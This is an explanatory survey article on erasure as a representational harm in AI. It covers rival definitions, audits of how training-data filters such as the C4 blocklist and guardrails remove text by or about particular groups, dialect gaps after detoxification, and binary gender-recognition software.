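# Erasure as a representational harm of AI systems and datasets

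## What erasure means and how to define it before measuring it

In AI research, erasure is the harm that an AI system or dataset does when it leaves out a social group, identity, culture or language, fails to recognise it, or treats it as the same as a dominant one. Suppose an image tagging system, which attaches descriptive words to pictures, has words for Christian objects but none for a menorah, the branched candle-holder of Jewish ritual. It will give a photograph of a menorah a vaguer label or none at all. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* and hold that such a system erases Judaism. No one in the example loses a job or money, but photo search and the image descriptions that blind users rely on both use tags, so whoever chooses the list of tags also decides what is worth naming.

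Researchers class erasure as a representational harm, meaning harm to a social group's standing that comes from how a system depicts, describes or fails to recognise the group. Allocational harm, by contrast, comes from unfairly withholding an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues drew this distinction in 2017. Katzman and colleagues add that a representational harm affects every member of the group, regardless of who appears in a given photograph.

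The distinction changes what an investigator has to prove. If erasure mattered only because it led to lost jobs, the investigator would have to show that it did. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue against requiring this in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some papers justified studying stereotypes by pointing to an imagined later effect, such as a biased filter for job applications, that they never measured. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, because language helps social hierarchies persist. On that view, an investigator of the menorah case doesn't have to show that anyone lost a job, but does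 have to explain whose standing suffers and why.

### From a clause to a category

In that 2020 survey, Blodgett and colleagues write that a representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or "fails to recognize their existence altogether". The last clause describes erasure, but they do not call it that. The word appears in their paper only in the title of a cited article on Tibet's minority languages. When they sorted the 146 papers, they used one category for stereotyping and a second for all other representational harms, since most of those papers were too unclear to sort further.

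Katzman and colleagues made erasure a category of representational harm, alongside stereotyping groups, demeaning them, and reifying them (treating socially made categories as natural and fixed). They describe two forms of erasure. In the first, a system fails to apply a correct tag for a group, or for an object or activity closely tied to the group's identity. For example, it might fail to tag a menorah, or not apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs. In the second, the system leaves out why group membership matters to the scene. Their example is a photograph of women suffragists marching, which a system tags "people", "walking" and "street". These tags would all pass an accuracy test, but they omit that the people are women protesting an injustice done to them as women.

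In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on harms from algorithms. They adopted Katzman's vocabulary but widened the definition of erasure from image tagging to algorithmic systems in general. In their definition, erasure means that people, attributes or artefacts associated with a group are systematically absent or under-represented. In one of their examples, a user planning a wedding with a same-sex partner searched the web for "lesbian wedding" and kept getting results for straight weddings.

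The word "systematically" in Shelby and colleagues' definition suggests a pattern, whereas Katzman and colleagues could point to a single picture. Shelby and colleagues also list the failure to acknowledge why membership in a group matters as a separate harm, "alienating". The suffragist photograph is therefore erasure on one list and alienation on the other, and an auditor who adds up cases from studies that follow different lists will get totals that mean little.

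Erasure also overlaps with harms that have their own literatures, and *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) explains how they differ. Stereotyping attaches a fixed, over-general belief to a group. This also hides the variety within the group, but the concern is mainly with the belief. Misgendering means referring to a person in gendered terms that do not match their gender. It is one way of erasing trans and nonbinary people, so it is a narrower idea than erasure. Unequal quality of service means that a system works worse for some people. For example, a tool may fail on the speech of people who use African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans. The unequal service is that these speakers lose the benefit of the tool, and the erasure is the implied message that AAL is not a legitimate way to speak.

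### Rival definitions

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms Using Speech Act Theory*, Emily Corvi and colleagues (2025) start from sentences instead of tags. Speech act theory studies what people do by saying things, such as promising, denying or excluding. Corvi and colleagues define erasure as speech that disempowers a social group by asserting sameness within a social hierarchy, and so helps to entrench that hierarchy. They divide it into two families of six patterns each. Equalising speech makes the hierarchy seem less unequal than it is, for example by saying that a persecution "wasn't that bad" for the people who suffered it. Homogenising speech presents members of different groups as alike, for example by asking whether two peoples aren't "basically the same".

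This gives annotators something definite to look for in a chatbot's replies, but it fits the menorah example less well. Although the list of patterns includes "failing to recognize" a group, the sample sentence for it is a flat denial that the group exists, which is different from a word missing from a tagger.

In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) sought the public's views on Corvi's definition. They held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants, about half of whom used AI in their work. Participants described their own experiences before anyone mentioned the word "erasure". They then proposed definitions and sorted sample sentences into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful, before finally reading Corvi and colleagues' definition.

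Participants largely accepted the definition. Their own definitions focused on harm to groups and on hierarchy, and their stories fell into both families. For example, one participant had identified as Taiwanese and was told, "you're a Chinese guy". Nobody offered an unprompted example for six of the twelve patterns, including open calls to exclude a group. Participants agreed that these patterns were erasure once they saw them on the handout, but that agreement is weak evidence because, as Nguyen and colleagues noticed, people who receive a finished definition tend to reply that it looks reasonable.

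The sorting exercise raised more difficulties. Participants often marked "No one has held a white man back" as harmful but not erasure, and did the same with a sentence that barred straight people from a place. One argued that keeping straight people out of a Pride event does not erase the part they play in society. Participants drew a similar distinction between statements about women's events. They saw a notice limiting an event to women as exclusion only, but saw one that added that trans women should stop "invading" women's spaces as erasure, because it denied that trans women are women. Corvi's list includes "no such group allowed" as a pattern without specifying which groups and hierarchies count, so it does not settle these cases. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a measure might score erasure of marginalised groups as more severe than the same words about a dominant group, which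 would keep dominant groups in the definition. The participants leaned politically liberal, which Nguyen and colleagues list as a limitation because judgements of erasure are politically contested. This limitation probably matters most for statements about dominant groups. More conservative participants might have sorted the sentence about white men differently, but six workshops in one city can't show whether they would have.

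Participants also found gaps in Corvi's definition. It applies to single utterances, but when they discussed a system that kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples, one said that it would be erasure "if it's systematic", meaning that it continued after a hundred prompts and not just in one story. Participants also wanted the definition to cover uncredited cultural contributions, such as when someone sells mahjong, a Chinese game, as a new invention. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding this to the list, but were more hesitant about a further suggestion, that labels like "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by making it easy to dismiss them, since those labels mark political positions and not marginalised social groups.

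*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) defines erasure more narrowly, as one of two kinds of omission. In the first kind, a system doesn't represent a group at all. In the second, which the paper calls erasure, the system gives the group the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, until what was distinctive about it is lost. For example, an image generator might never produce a picture of a group's weddings, or it might respond to a request for one with a white dress and a church. Only the second would be erasure in this sense. The distinction is useful because the two failures need different tests. Counting absences would detect the missing weddings but not the substituted symbols. But Engelmann and Susser don't apply the distinction consistently. Their own example of erasure is the lack of image labels for nonbinary people, which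 looks at least as much like plain absence, and they later describe erasure as the systematic omission of a group's cultural symbols. It is safer to use the word for both failures, as long as the investigator records which one occurred.

Engelmann and Susser argue that inaccuracy alone can't explain why either failure is wrong, because groups change and disagree about themselves, and because an accurate picture can also keep people down. They borrow a standard from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, "parity of participation", under which an output is unjust when it helps prevent people from dealing with one another as peers. They accept that this standard doesn't yield a score, and say the public has to debate how to apply it.

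Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that most definitions of representational harm rest on "behavioral evidence of harm, rather than the harm itself". In their view, these definitions cover what people and societies observably do to a group, such as discriminating against it, but leave out changes in how people think and feel. In their case study, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of men. They ask whether a girl who reads the list now thinks of soccer as something for other people, or feels more stress about playing it, and they point to existing psychological questionnaires that could help to find out.

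This is hard to carry out. Chien and Danks concede that surveying users after every conversation would irritate them and bias the answers, so researchers will often still have to infer the inner change from behaviour. Their view is also in tension with that of Katzman and colleagues, who see the damage as a loss of group standing, which could happen without any one member feeling it. Still, the objection limits what a study of outputs can claim. A count of untagged menorahs is a finding about a system, and researchers need to state a further argument to show that it amounts to a harm.

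### Six things to settle before measuring

Liu and colleagues list the parts that any definition of erasure must specify for the case at hand, instead of proposing another fixed definition for everyone to use. They define erasure as a de-emphasis of a target in an object of analysis that ought to reflect some base knowledge. The de-emphasis is identified by comparing the object with an alternative that does less to reproduce certain background conditions. In their worked example, a system summarises news articles, and its summary of an article about a police shooting includes the sentence "He then died in an officer-involved shooting." The wording seems off, and the question is whether it is erasure.

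1. The target is who or what is said to be erased: an identity, a language variety, a topic, a history. Here it is the part that police officers played in the man's death. The target need not be the party that suffers. Liu and colleagues note that when people tell colonial history without mentioning the colonising states, the harm falls on Indigenous communities and not on those states. The police, likewise, lose nothing by this summary.

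2. The object of analysis is where the investigator looks. Here it is the text of the summary.

3. The background conditions are the social or historical patterns that an output should not reproduce, and which make an omission a wrong. Here they are the news media's habits of playing down the police's use of deadly force and obscuring their role in it. The investigator has to find support for this in research on the press, since no amount of staring at the summary will supply it.

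4. The base knowledge is the information that the output should reflect. For a summary, that is the source article. If the article nowhere says who fired, the summary cannot be blamed for leaving it out.

5. The alternative is the better output, written out in full. Liu and colleagues propose "police officers shot and killed him."

6. The de-emphasis is whatever makes the target less prominent in the actual output than in the alternative. Liu and colleagues mention the passive voice, but this sentence works by other means, which they describe in an appendix drawing on an earlier study of how the media report police killings. "Died" is a verb that needs no killer, and "officer-involved shooting" is a noun phrase that leaves open who shot whom.

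If the article did say that officers fired, and the pattern in the press is real, then the summary erases the officers' role. Someone who disagrees can now say which of the six entries they reject. An investigator can start with a sentence that sounds wrong, as above, or start with a known pattern in the press and look for it in a summariser's output.

The base knowledge entry is easy to fill in for a summary or a translation, because the output can be compared with a source text. It is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may expect it to know more than its training data contains. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system trained only on English text. Its users may still reasonably expect good answers about non-Western traditions, so its English-only training doesn't excuse poor ones, even if it explains them.

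The better alternative may be an output the system cannot produce. An investigator can still name a third gender label as the better output for a classifier that has only two, or "menorah" for a tagger that lacks the word. Sometimes nobody knows what the better output would be. The philosopher Warmhold Jan Thomas Mollema, whose 2025 paper Liu and colleagues discuss, asks what a chatbot should answer to "What gives life to the body?" The usual reply draws on Western biology and Christianity and leaves out, for instance, the concepts of the Akan people of West Africa. Mollema does not want Akan answers by default either. Liu and colleagues still urge investigators to write down their best attempt at describing the better output. Few of the nine NLP papers on erasure that they reviewed do this, so readers often have to guess what the researchers would have counted as success.

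Most of the disagreement is about background conditions. Liu and colleagues find that much existing work underspecifies them. One example is a study of how often language models name each country, where it is unclear why the models' output should match population figures. The New York disagreement over dominant groups is also about background conditions. Under the six-part definition, white men or straight people can be a target, but whoever makes the claim must name the social or historical pattern that the output repeats and defend calling that pattern undesirable. The target also need not be a group. Liu and colleagues allow that an automatic meeting summary may erase one employee if colleagues have routinely overlooked that employee's contributions before.

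De-emphasis can come from adding something false as well as from leaving something out. In 2013, the British diver Tom Daley announced a relationship with a man and said "of course I still fancy girls", but most newspapers called him gay, which media scholars have described as the erasure of bisexuality. A list can also de-emphasize people by giving a place to the wrong person. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Claude and ChatGPT answered a request for three female deep-learning researchers with lists that included Yoshua Bengio, a man. Because of cases like this, Liu and colleagues resist the idea that erasure is always a matter of statistics over many outputs. The workshop participants had a point about love stories, where no single story is at fault, but a single list that includes Bengio is enough to show erasure.

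An analysis of erasure can examine decisions made while a system is being built, as well as the system's outputs. Liu and colleagues developed their definition for outputs, but they note that these decisions can also cause erasure. Blodgett and colleagues repeat a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for the voice assistant Siri. The team had already covered Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and when the employee asked about African American English, the boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market". Testing Siri's answers would not have revealed this conversation. Choosing training data is another such decision, though it is often better documented.

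## Checking whose text is removed from training data

Developers of large language models take most of their training text from the web, usually starting from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raw pages are full of menus, spam, repeated text and pornography, so developers first extract the text, keep pages that a program identifies as being in the right language, and delete duplicates. Many then apply further filters. A blocklist removes every text that contains a listed word. A quality filter keeps web text that resembles a sample judged to be good, such as Wikipedia. A toxicity classifier scores text for hateful or offensive content, and developers discard text that scores too high. Once the model is in use, a guardrail may screen prompts and outputs in a similar way.

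Any of these filters can remove one group's writing more often than another's. In the six-part definition, the object of analysis is then the dataset, and the alternative is the dataset that a different filter would have left. An audit has four steps:

1. Identify the text related to the group, such as text in its language variety or text that mentions its members.
2. Run each filter separately on text that no one has filtered yet.
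3. Compare the share of the group's text that the filter removes with the share of other text.
4. Have people read a sample of what the filter removed, and check that the first step identified the right text.

### The C4 blocklist

The best-studied case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, an English dataset that Google researchers made from Common Crawl to train the T5 model. They removed every page containing a word from a blocklist first compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist. To identify text in African American Language (AAL), Dodge and colleagues used a classifier published in 2016 by Su Lin Blodgett and two other researchers, who trained it on 60 million tweets and census data about where the tweets came from. The classifier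 estimates the probabilities that a document is in AAL, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a fourth category, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to the most probable one. By this measure, the blocklist removed 42% of AAL documents and 32% of Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of White-aligned ones.

Dodge and colleagues also examined what the list had removed. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics. In a small check by hand, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the documents checked were therefore of the kind the list's users wanted to remove, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues call the exclusion an allocational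 harm, since models trained on such data will serve the excluded groups badly. It may also count as erasure, because the dataset leaves out these groups' language and accounts of their lives.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same classifier in *Data Caricatures*, a study of 12 training datasets.

| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | about 395 million | about 365 million | about 8% |
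| Documents classed as AAL | 447,032 | 280,604 | about 37% |

The list removed 166,428 of the 447,032 documents classed as AAL, nearly five times the rate for the corpus as a whole.

This result depends on the classifier, which is poor at recognising AAL on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 documents. Where the classifier gave a probability of AAL between 0.5 and 0.6, the annotators found features of AAL in 44.7% of documents. Where the probability was above 0.9, they found them in only 23.0%, although the share should rise with the classifier's confidence. Many of the wrongly classed documents were lists of search terms or of the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents fall in the probability bands that the annotators sampled, so most seem to have scored below 0.5, where nobody checked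 them.

Misclassified documents could change the 37% removal rate. Suppose that 40% of the documents classified as AAL that stayed in C4 really contain AAL. If the same is true of the removed documents, the removal rate is still 37%. If only 20% of the removed documents contain AAL, the rate drops to about 23%. The share would have to be about 6% for the rate to fall to the 8% for the whole corpus. This calculation ignores any AAL that the classifier missed, but it suggests that the disparity is real and that its size is uncertain. Deas and colleagues also ran a separate program that detects 17 grammatical features of AAL, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were less frequent with the blocklist than without it.

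However, AAL is rare in training data mostly because the crawl contains few AAL pages, even before the blocklist is applied. Documents classed as AAL made up only 0.11% of the corpus without the blocklist, against 0.07% with it.

Blocklists are also an old technique, so Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Of these, 13 gave AAL documents lower average scores than documents in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans and found, for example, on Wikipedia. The lower scores may have causes other than dialect. The AAL documents in this test all had a classifier score of at least 0.8, the range in which annotators had confirmed the fewest C4 documents as AAL. Some may have been lists of artists' names, which are reasonable to filter out. They were also about a third shorter on average than the comparison documents, and length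 alone can affect a quality score. In a second test, on texts known to contain AAL, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation above both song lyrics and tweets. That test included no White Mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties differently.

### Filters that cut in opposite directions

Filters use different criteria, so they can also differ in whom they remove. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on five Common Crawl samples of about 100,000 documents each. They identified named people, looked up their gender and origin in the database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The C4 blocklist, whose most frequent matches are sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter trained to recognise text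 like Wikipedia removed more mentions of Western men (15.1%) than of Western women (12.7%).

If the two filters act independently, a developer who applied both would lose about 16% of the mentions of Western women and 17% of those of Western men. An audit of the finished dataset would find almost no difference, even though the filters had removed different kinds of text about each group. The second step of the audit therefore runs each filter separately. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from the filters working as their developers intended. The method also counts only people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it does not measure how filters treat everyone else.

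A quality filter's results depend heavily on the sample it learned from. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creators. Filters trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia link to gave high scores to news sites, and one trained on Wikipedia itself favoured research and film over cleaning services. Websites of people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the effect was small. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove websites from Eastern Asia as websites from Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified English pages with foreign names, or pages in two languages, as non-English. Contrary to the expected hierarchy, the filters generally scored individuals above organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its websites'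 scores.

Quality filters can also learn to reward features unrelated to quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a filter that learned to score shorter texts higher because its sample of good text happened to be shorter. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. An auditor who compares two groups' writing should match lengths too.

### Filters and guardrails in 2026

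In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four training-data filters and three guardrails, again using sentences from Common Crawl. They report how often each system flagged sentences that mention transgender people and sentences that mention cisgender people (people whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth).

| System | Transgender mentions flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged |
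|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| HateBERT (toxicity classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 38.1% | 21.5% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 48.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 68.3% | 43.6% |

Stranisci and colleagues state that they computed these rates on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The rates therefore show what share of the flagged sentences each filter caught, not how often a group's mentions are flagged overall, so the first row doesn't mean that the blocklist removes three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people, and the filters together flag 100 of the former and 200 of the latter. If the blocklist flags 77 of the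 100 and 97 of the 200, the table would show about 77% and 49%, even though the blocklist would have removed more sentences about cisgender people. The guardrail rates have the same problem. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard often flag the same sentences as the blocklist, so if more of the flagged sentences about transgender people contain sexual words, the guardrails' rates for that group will rise too.

The stated base may be wrong. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group. They add up to about 101% for transgender mentions but only 77% for cisgender mentions. Until someone explains this shortfall, the table can't be used to measure erasure, though it is a reason to repeat the audit on unfiltered text.

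The most extreme figures are for Central America. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning the region or its people and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, while HateBERT flagged 0.4%. Many of these sentences may have come from a few repetitive adult pages, or the program may have matched a word that meant something else. Either is more likely than almost every ordinary sentence about Central America containing a sexual word. Stranisci and colleagues don't describe removing duplicates, which would have helped to rule out repetitive pages as the cause.

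For the audit's fourth step, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails had flagged. One sentence they would have kept compared a film's drag queen to the late activist Sylvia Rivera. But Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately picked many doubtful sentences, on which the systems disagreed, so the students might have approved of a larger share of the removals in an ordinary sample. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgements, and they sometimes gave opposing reasons for similar text. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads treated women as commodities, and others for keeping because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

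### How detoxifying a model can make it worse at a dialect

Toxicity classifiers can also affect a model after its initial training, when developers use them to make it produce less offensive text. The bias begins with the people who label the examples. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The more a tweet resembled AAL, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although AAL speakers understand both as harmless.

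A classifier trained on such labels repeats their mistakes. When Sap and colleagues trained one on the first collection, it wrongly labeled 46.3% of inoffensive AAL tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of inoffensive White-aligned tweets. They identified dialect with the same 2016 classifier that later struggled on web pages, though here it was applied to tweets, the kind of text it was trained on. They also ran a check that did not depend on that classifier, using tweets from users who had stated their own race, and found that tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive.

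Developers then use the biased labels or classifier to change the model. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One trained the model further on text labelled non-toxic, which contains little AAL, so the model lost some of what it had learned about the dialect. The other three used a classifier or a second model to steer GPT-2's output away from toxic text, or to pick the least toxic of ten attempts. If the classifier mistakes AAL for toxicity, these methods also make the model less likely to produce AAL.

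Xu and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, perplexity on AAL was already about three times that on White-aligned English, and with the strongest steering it reached almost 400 times. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations of AAL tweets as less fluent and less on topic than those of White-aligned tweets. But all four methods reduced toxicity, and only one produced the factor of 400.

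Newer models still handle dialects unequally, but it is less clear that detoxification is to blame. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave GPT-5.5 and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in AAL. Every family did worse on the AAL versions. To test whether the gap came from how models normally split words into pieces, Yang made some of them read text letter by letter, but the gap remained. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports drops of 7 to 20 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when researchers rewrote the questions in African American or Singaporean English. Those figures overstate the effect of dialect because they cover only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, and almost any rewording would lower a perfect score.

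The closest modern equivalent of the old toxicity classifier is the reward model, which scores a language model's possible replies so that developers can train it towards the ones people would like. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them. On average, the reward models' choices matched people's preferences 4 percentage points less often when a program had translated the prompts and replies into AAL. All 17 gave higher scores to the original replies than to the translated ones. But the translations may simply have sounded odd, since AAL speakers had rated the naturalness of one of the translation methods at only about 3 out of 5. On pairs that people had written, nine reward models scored the AAL version significantly higher and six significantly lower.

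A more direct test is to compare a model with and without its safety training, and *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) describes such a comparison on a small Llama 3.1 model. Without safety training, the model's accuracy on AAL questions fell by 1%, and its explanations to AAL users became even simpler, which the researchers count as a larger bias. If safety training caused the dialect problem, the version without it should have treated AAL more like standard English. However, the comparison covers only one small model, whose safety training was not the detoxification that Xu and colleagues studied. Xu and colleagues' explanation is convincing for GPT-2, but for current models the evidence shows a gap between AAL and standard English without showing that detoxification causes it.

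### The case for filtering, and the repairs

Developers still have reasons to filter training data. Unfiltered web text contains a great deal of abuse aimed at the same groups that filters under-represent. The C4 blocklist lowered the share of AAL documents that three native speakers judged stereotyped or inappropriate, though these annotators hardly agreed on which documents those were. More AAL-like text is also not always better. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 documents with AAL features were probably not by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Lucy and colleagues add that some authors would rather not have their writing in training data.

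Quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters. In the experiment by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but kept over 90% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. A developer who drops the blocklist, as Dodge and colleagues recommend, therefore needs another way to find abuse.

One option is to judge words in context, which Sap and colleagues tried with human annotators. When they told annotators that a tweet was probably in AAL, the share of AAL tweets rated as offensive to someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. This takes little work beyond the extra instructions, but it relies on guessing the dialect correctly, and the annotators may have been trying not to seem prejudiced.

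Automating the same judgement has gone less well. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five annotators from the relevant community judged each post. No system agreed with them reliably, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions. The comparison puts the systems at a slight disadvantage, because the annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, and the prompts, as Chance and Chang describe them, don't include this. The systems, which included GPT-4o, were also not the newest. Even so, a developer can't assume that replacing a word list with a language model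 will solve the problem.

An easier fix is to publish how often each filter flags text about or by different groups, as Stranisci and colleagues propose. Developers could do this without having to keep harmful text, and outsiders could see which filter causes a disparity. Developers would have to compute the rates on unfiltered text and publish a sample checked by hand, or the rates would have the problems described above. The main obstacle is developers' unwillingness to share this information. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now mostly keep their filtering code and its results private. Outsiders could audit C4 only because versions with and without the blocklist were both public.

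Publishing removal rates won't add text that the crawl never contained. For African American Language (AAL), Deas and colleagues recommend involving its speakers in choosing sources, especially for models meant for medical or legal use. Transcripts of natural conversation would represent the dialect better than song lyrics do, but few are online, and collecting more requires the speakers' consent. A model trained on these transcripts wouldn't have to write in AAL. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. Such users may want a chatbot to understand their dialect without imitating it.

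## Testing whether a system recognises gender identities and languages

Developers choose both the text a system learns from and the answers it can give. A form with two gender options can't record a third, and a translation app can't offer a language that its developers haven't added. An investigator should start by listing the labels, pronouns or languages that the system offers. If a group's option is missing, the system will fail on that group every time, and an accuracy test would add no information. If the option exists, the investigator can test how often the system uses it correctly.

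Chatbots and image captioning systems can produce any word, so they have no fixed list of outputs to check. An investigator has to test them with examples, and the testing tools may also have gaps. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) matched the words in captions to entries in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary that lacks "non-binary" and "genderqueer". Their program could therefore have missed those words even in captions that used them. For some comparisons, they also used annotators' labels of the largest person in each photograph as male or female, and they concede that this may itself have erased people.

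### Five ways to measure recognition

Katzman and colleagues sorted existing tests of image taggers into five approaches. They illustrated how each could detect erasure, using invented examples.

| Approach | What the tester does | Example of erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Looks for particular tags or images | The tagger has a tag for the Bible but none for the Quran or the Torah |
| Distribution | Compares how often tags or groups occur | The tagger names dishes from the Global North but tags those from the Global South "food" |
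| Performance | Compares accuracy between groups | The tagger identifies objects more accurately in photographs from the Global North |
| Perturbation | Changes one thing in an image and runs the tagger again | The tagger fails to apply "person" after the tester adds an assistive device |
| Internals | Examines which parts of an image influence a tag | The tagger ignores wheelchair users when it tags a group "people" |

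Katzman and colleagues warn that no single approach is definitive. A tagger could pass the incidence test because it has the tag "Torah" but fail the performance test because it never applies that tag. The distribution approach needs a reference distribution, the shares that the tester expects to find. Researchers typically choose equal shares for every group, which is convenient, but they have to justify it. Each approach can also measure stereotyping or demeaning, so researchers have to state which harm they are looking for.

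Wang and colleagues trace where a captioning system loses information by comparing the labels people gave an image, the vision model's labels, the captions people wrote, and the system's own caption. If the vision model labels a wheelchair but the system's caption omits it, the language model either dropped the wheelchair or learned from people's captions to leave wheelchairs out.

### Gender recognition from faces

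Automatic gender recognition is software that infers a person's gender from a face, body, voice or name. Most of it has only two labels, male and female, so it mislabels every nonbinary person, and better cameras or more training photographs can't change that. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 people into men and women, and ten of them are nonbinary. If it labels the other 990 correctly, its accuracy is 99%, even though it is wrong about all ten nonbinary people.

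Researchers built this assumption into the field early on. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading venues. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as physical. The last two figures are lower partly because many papers didn't discuss those points. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a face their software had tagged as female belonged to "a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be transgender.

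Keyes also looked at 12 papers that used such software to study people, mostly on social networks, and none mentioned transgender people. One paper compared the software's labels with how Twitter users described themselves. The labels matched for 82% of users who used words such as "wife" or "mother", and for 86% of those who used words such as "husband" or "dad". But the comparison, like the software, used only two genders, so it couldn't have revealed that a category was missing.

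Keyes's figures describe research papers, whereas Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested products in *How Computers See Gender*. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts, and ran them through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

| Hashtag | Average accuracy | Range across the four services |
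|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1–100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4–99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4–94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7–76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% |

Scheuerman and colleagues calculated the zero in the last row from the two labels, without measurement. They measured the figures for trans men and trans women, which better training might improve. Including the last row in an audit lowers the average from 88% for the first four hashtags to 51% for all seven.

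Hashtags are an imperfect guide to gender, since a trans man may tag his photograph #man. The test also used only clear pictures of single faces, so the services may do worse on ordinary photographs. Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed the images after the analysis to protect the people in them, so nobody can run the same test on newer systems.

Two of the large vendors have since stopped offering general gender labelling. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* reports that in February 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image service, on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal gender. In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering gender inference to new customers of its face-analysis service and gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. Microsoft kept it for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app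 for blind people.

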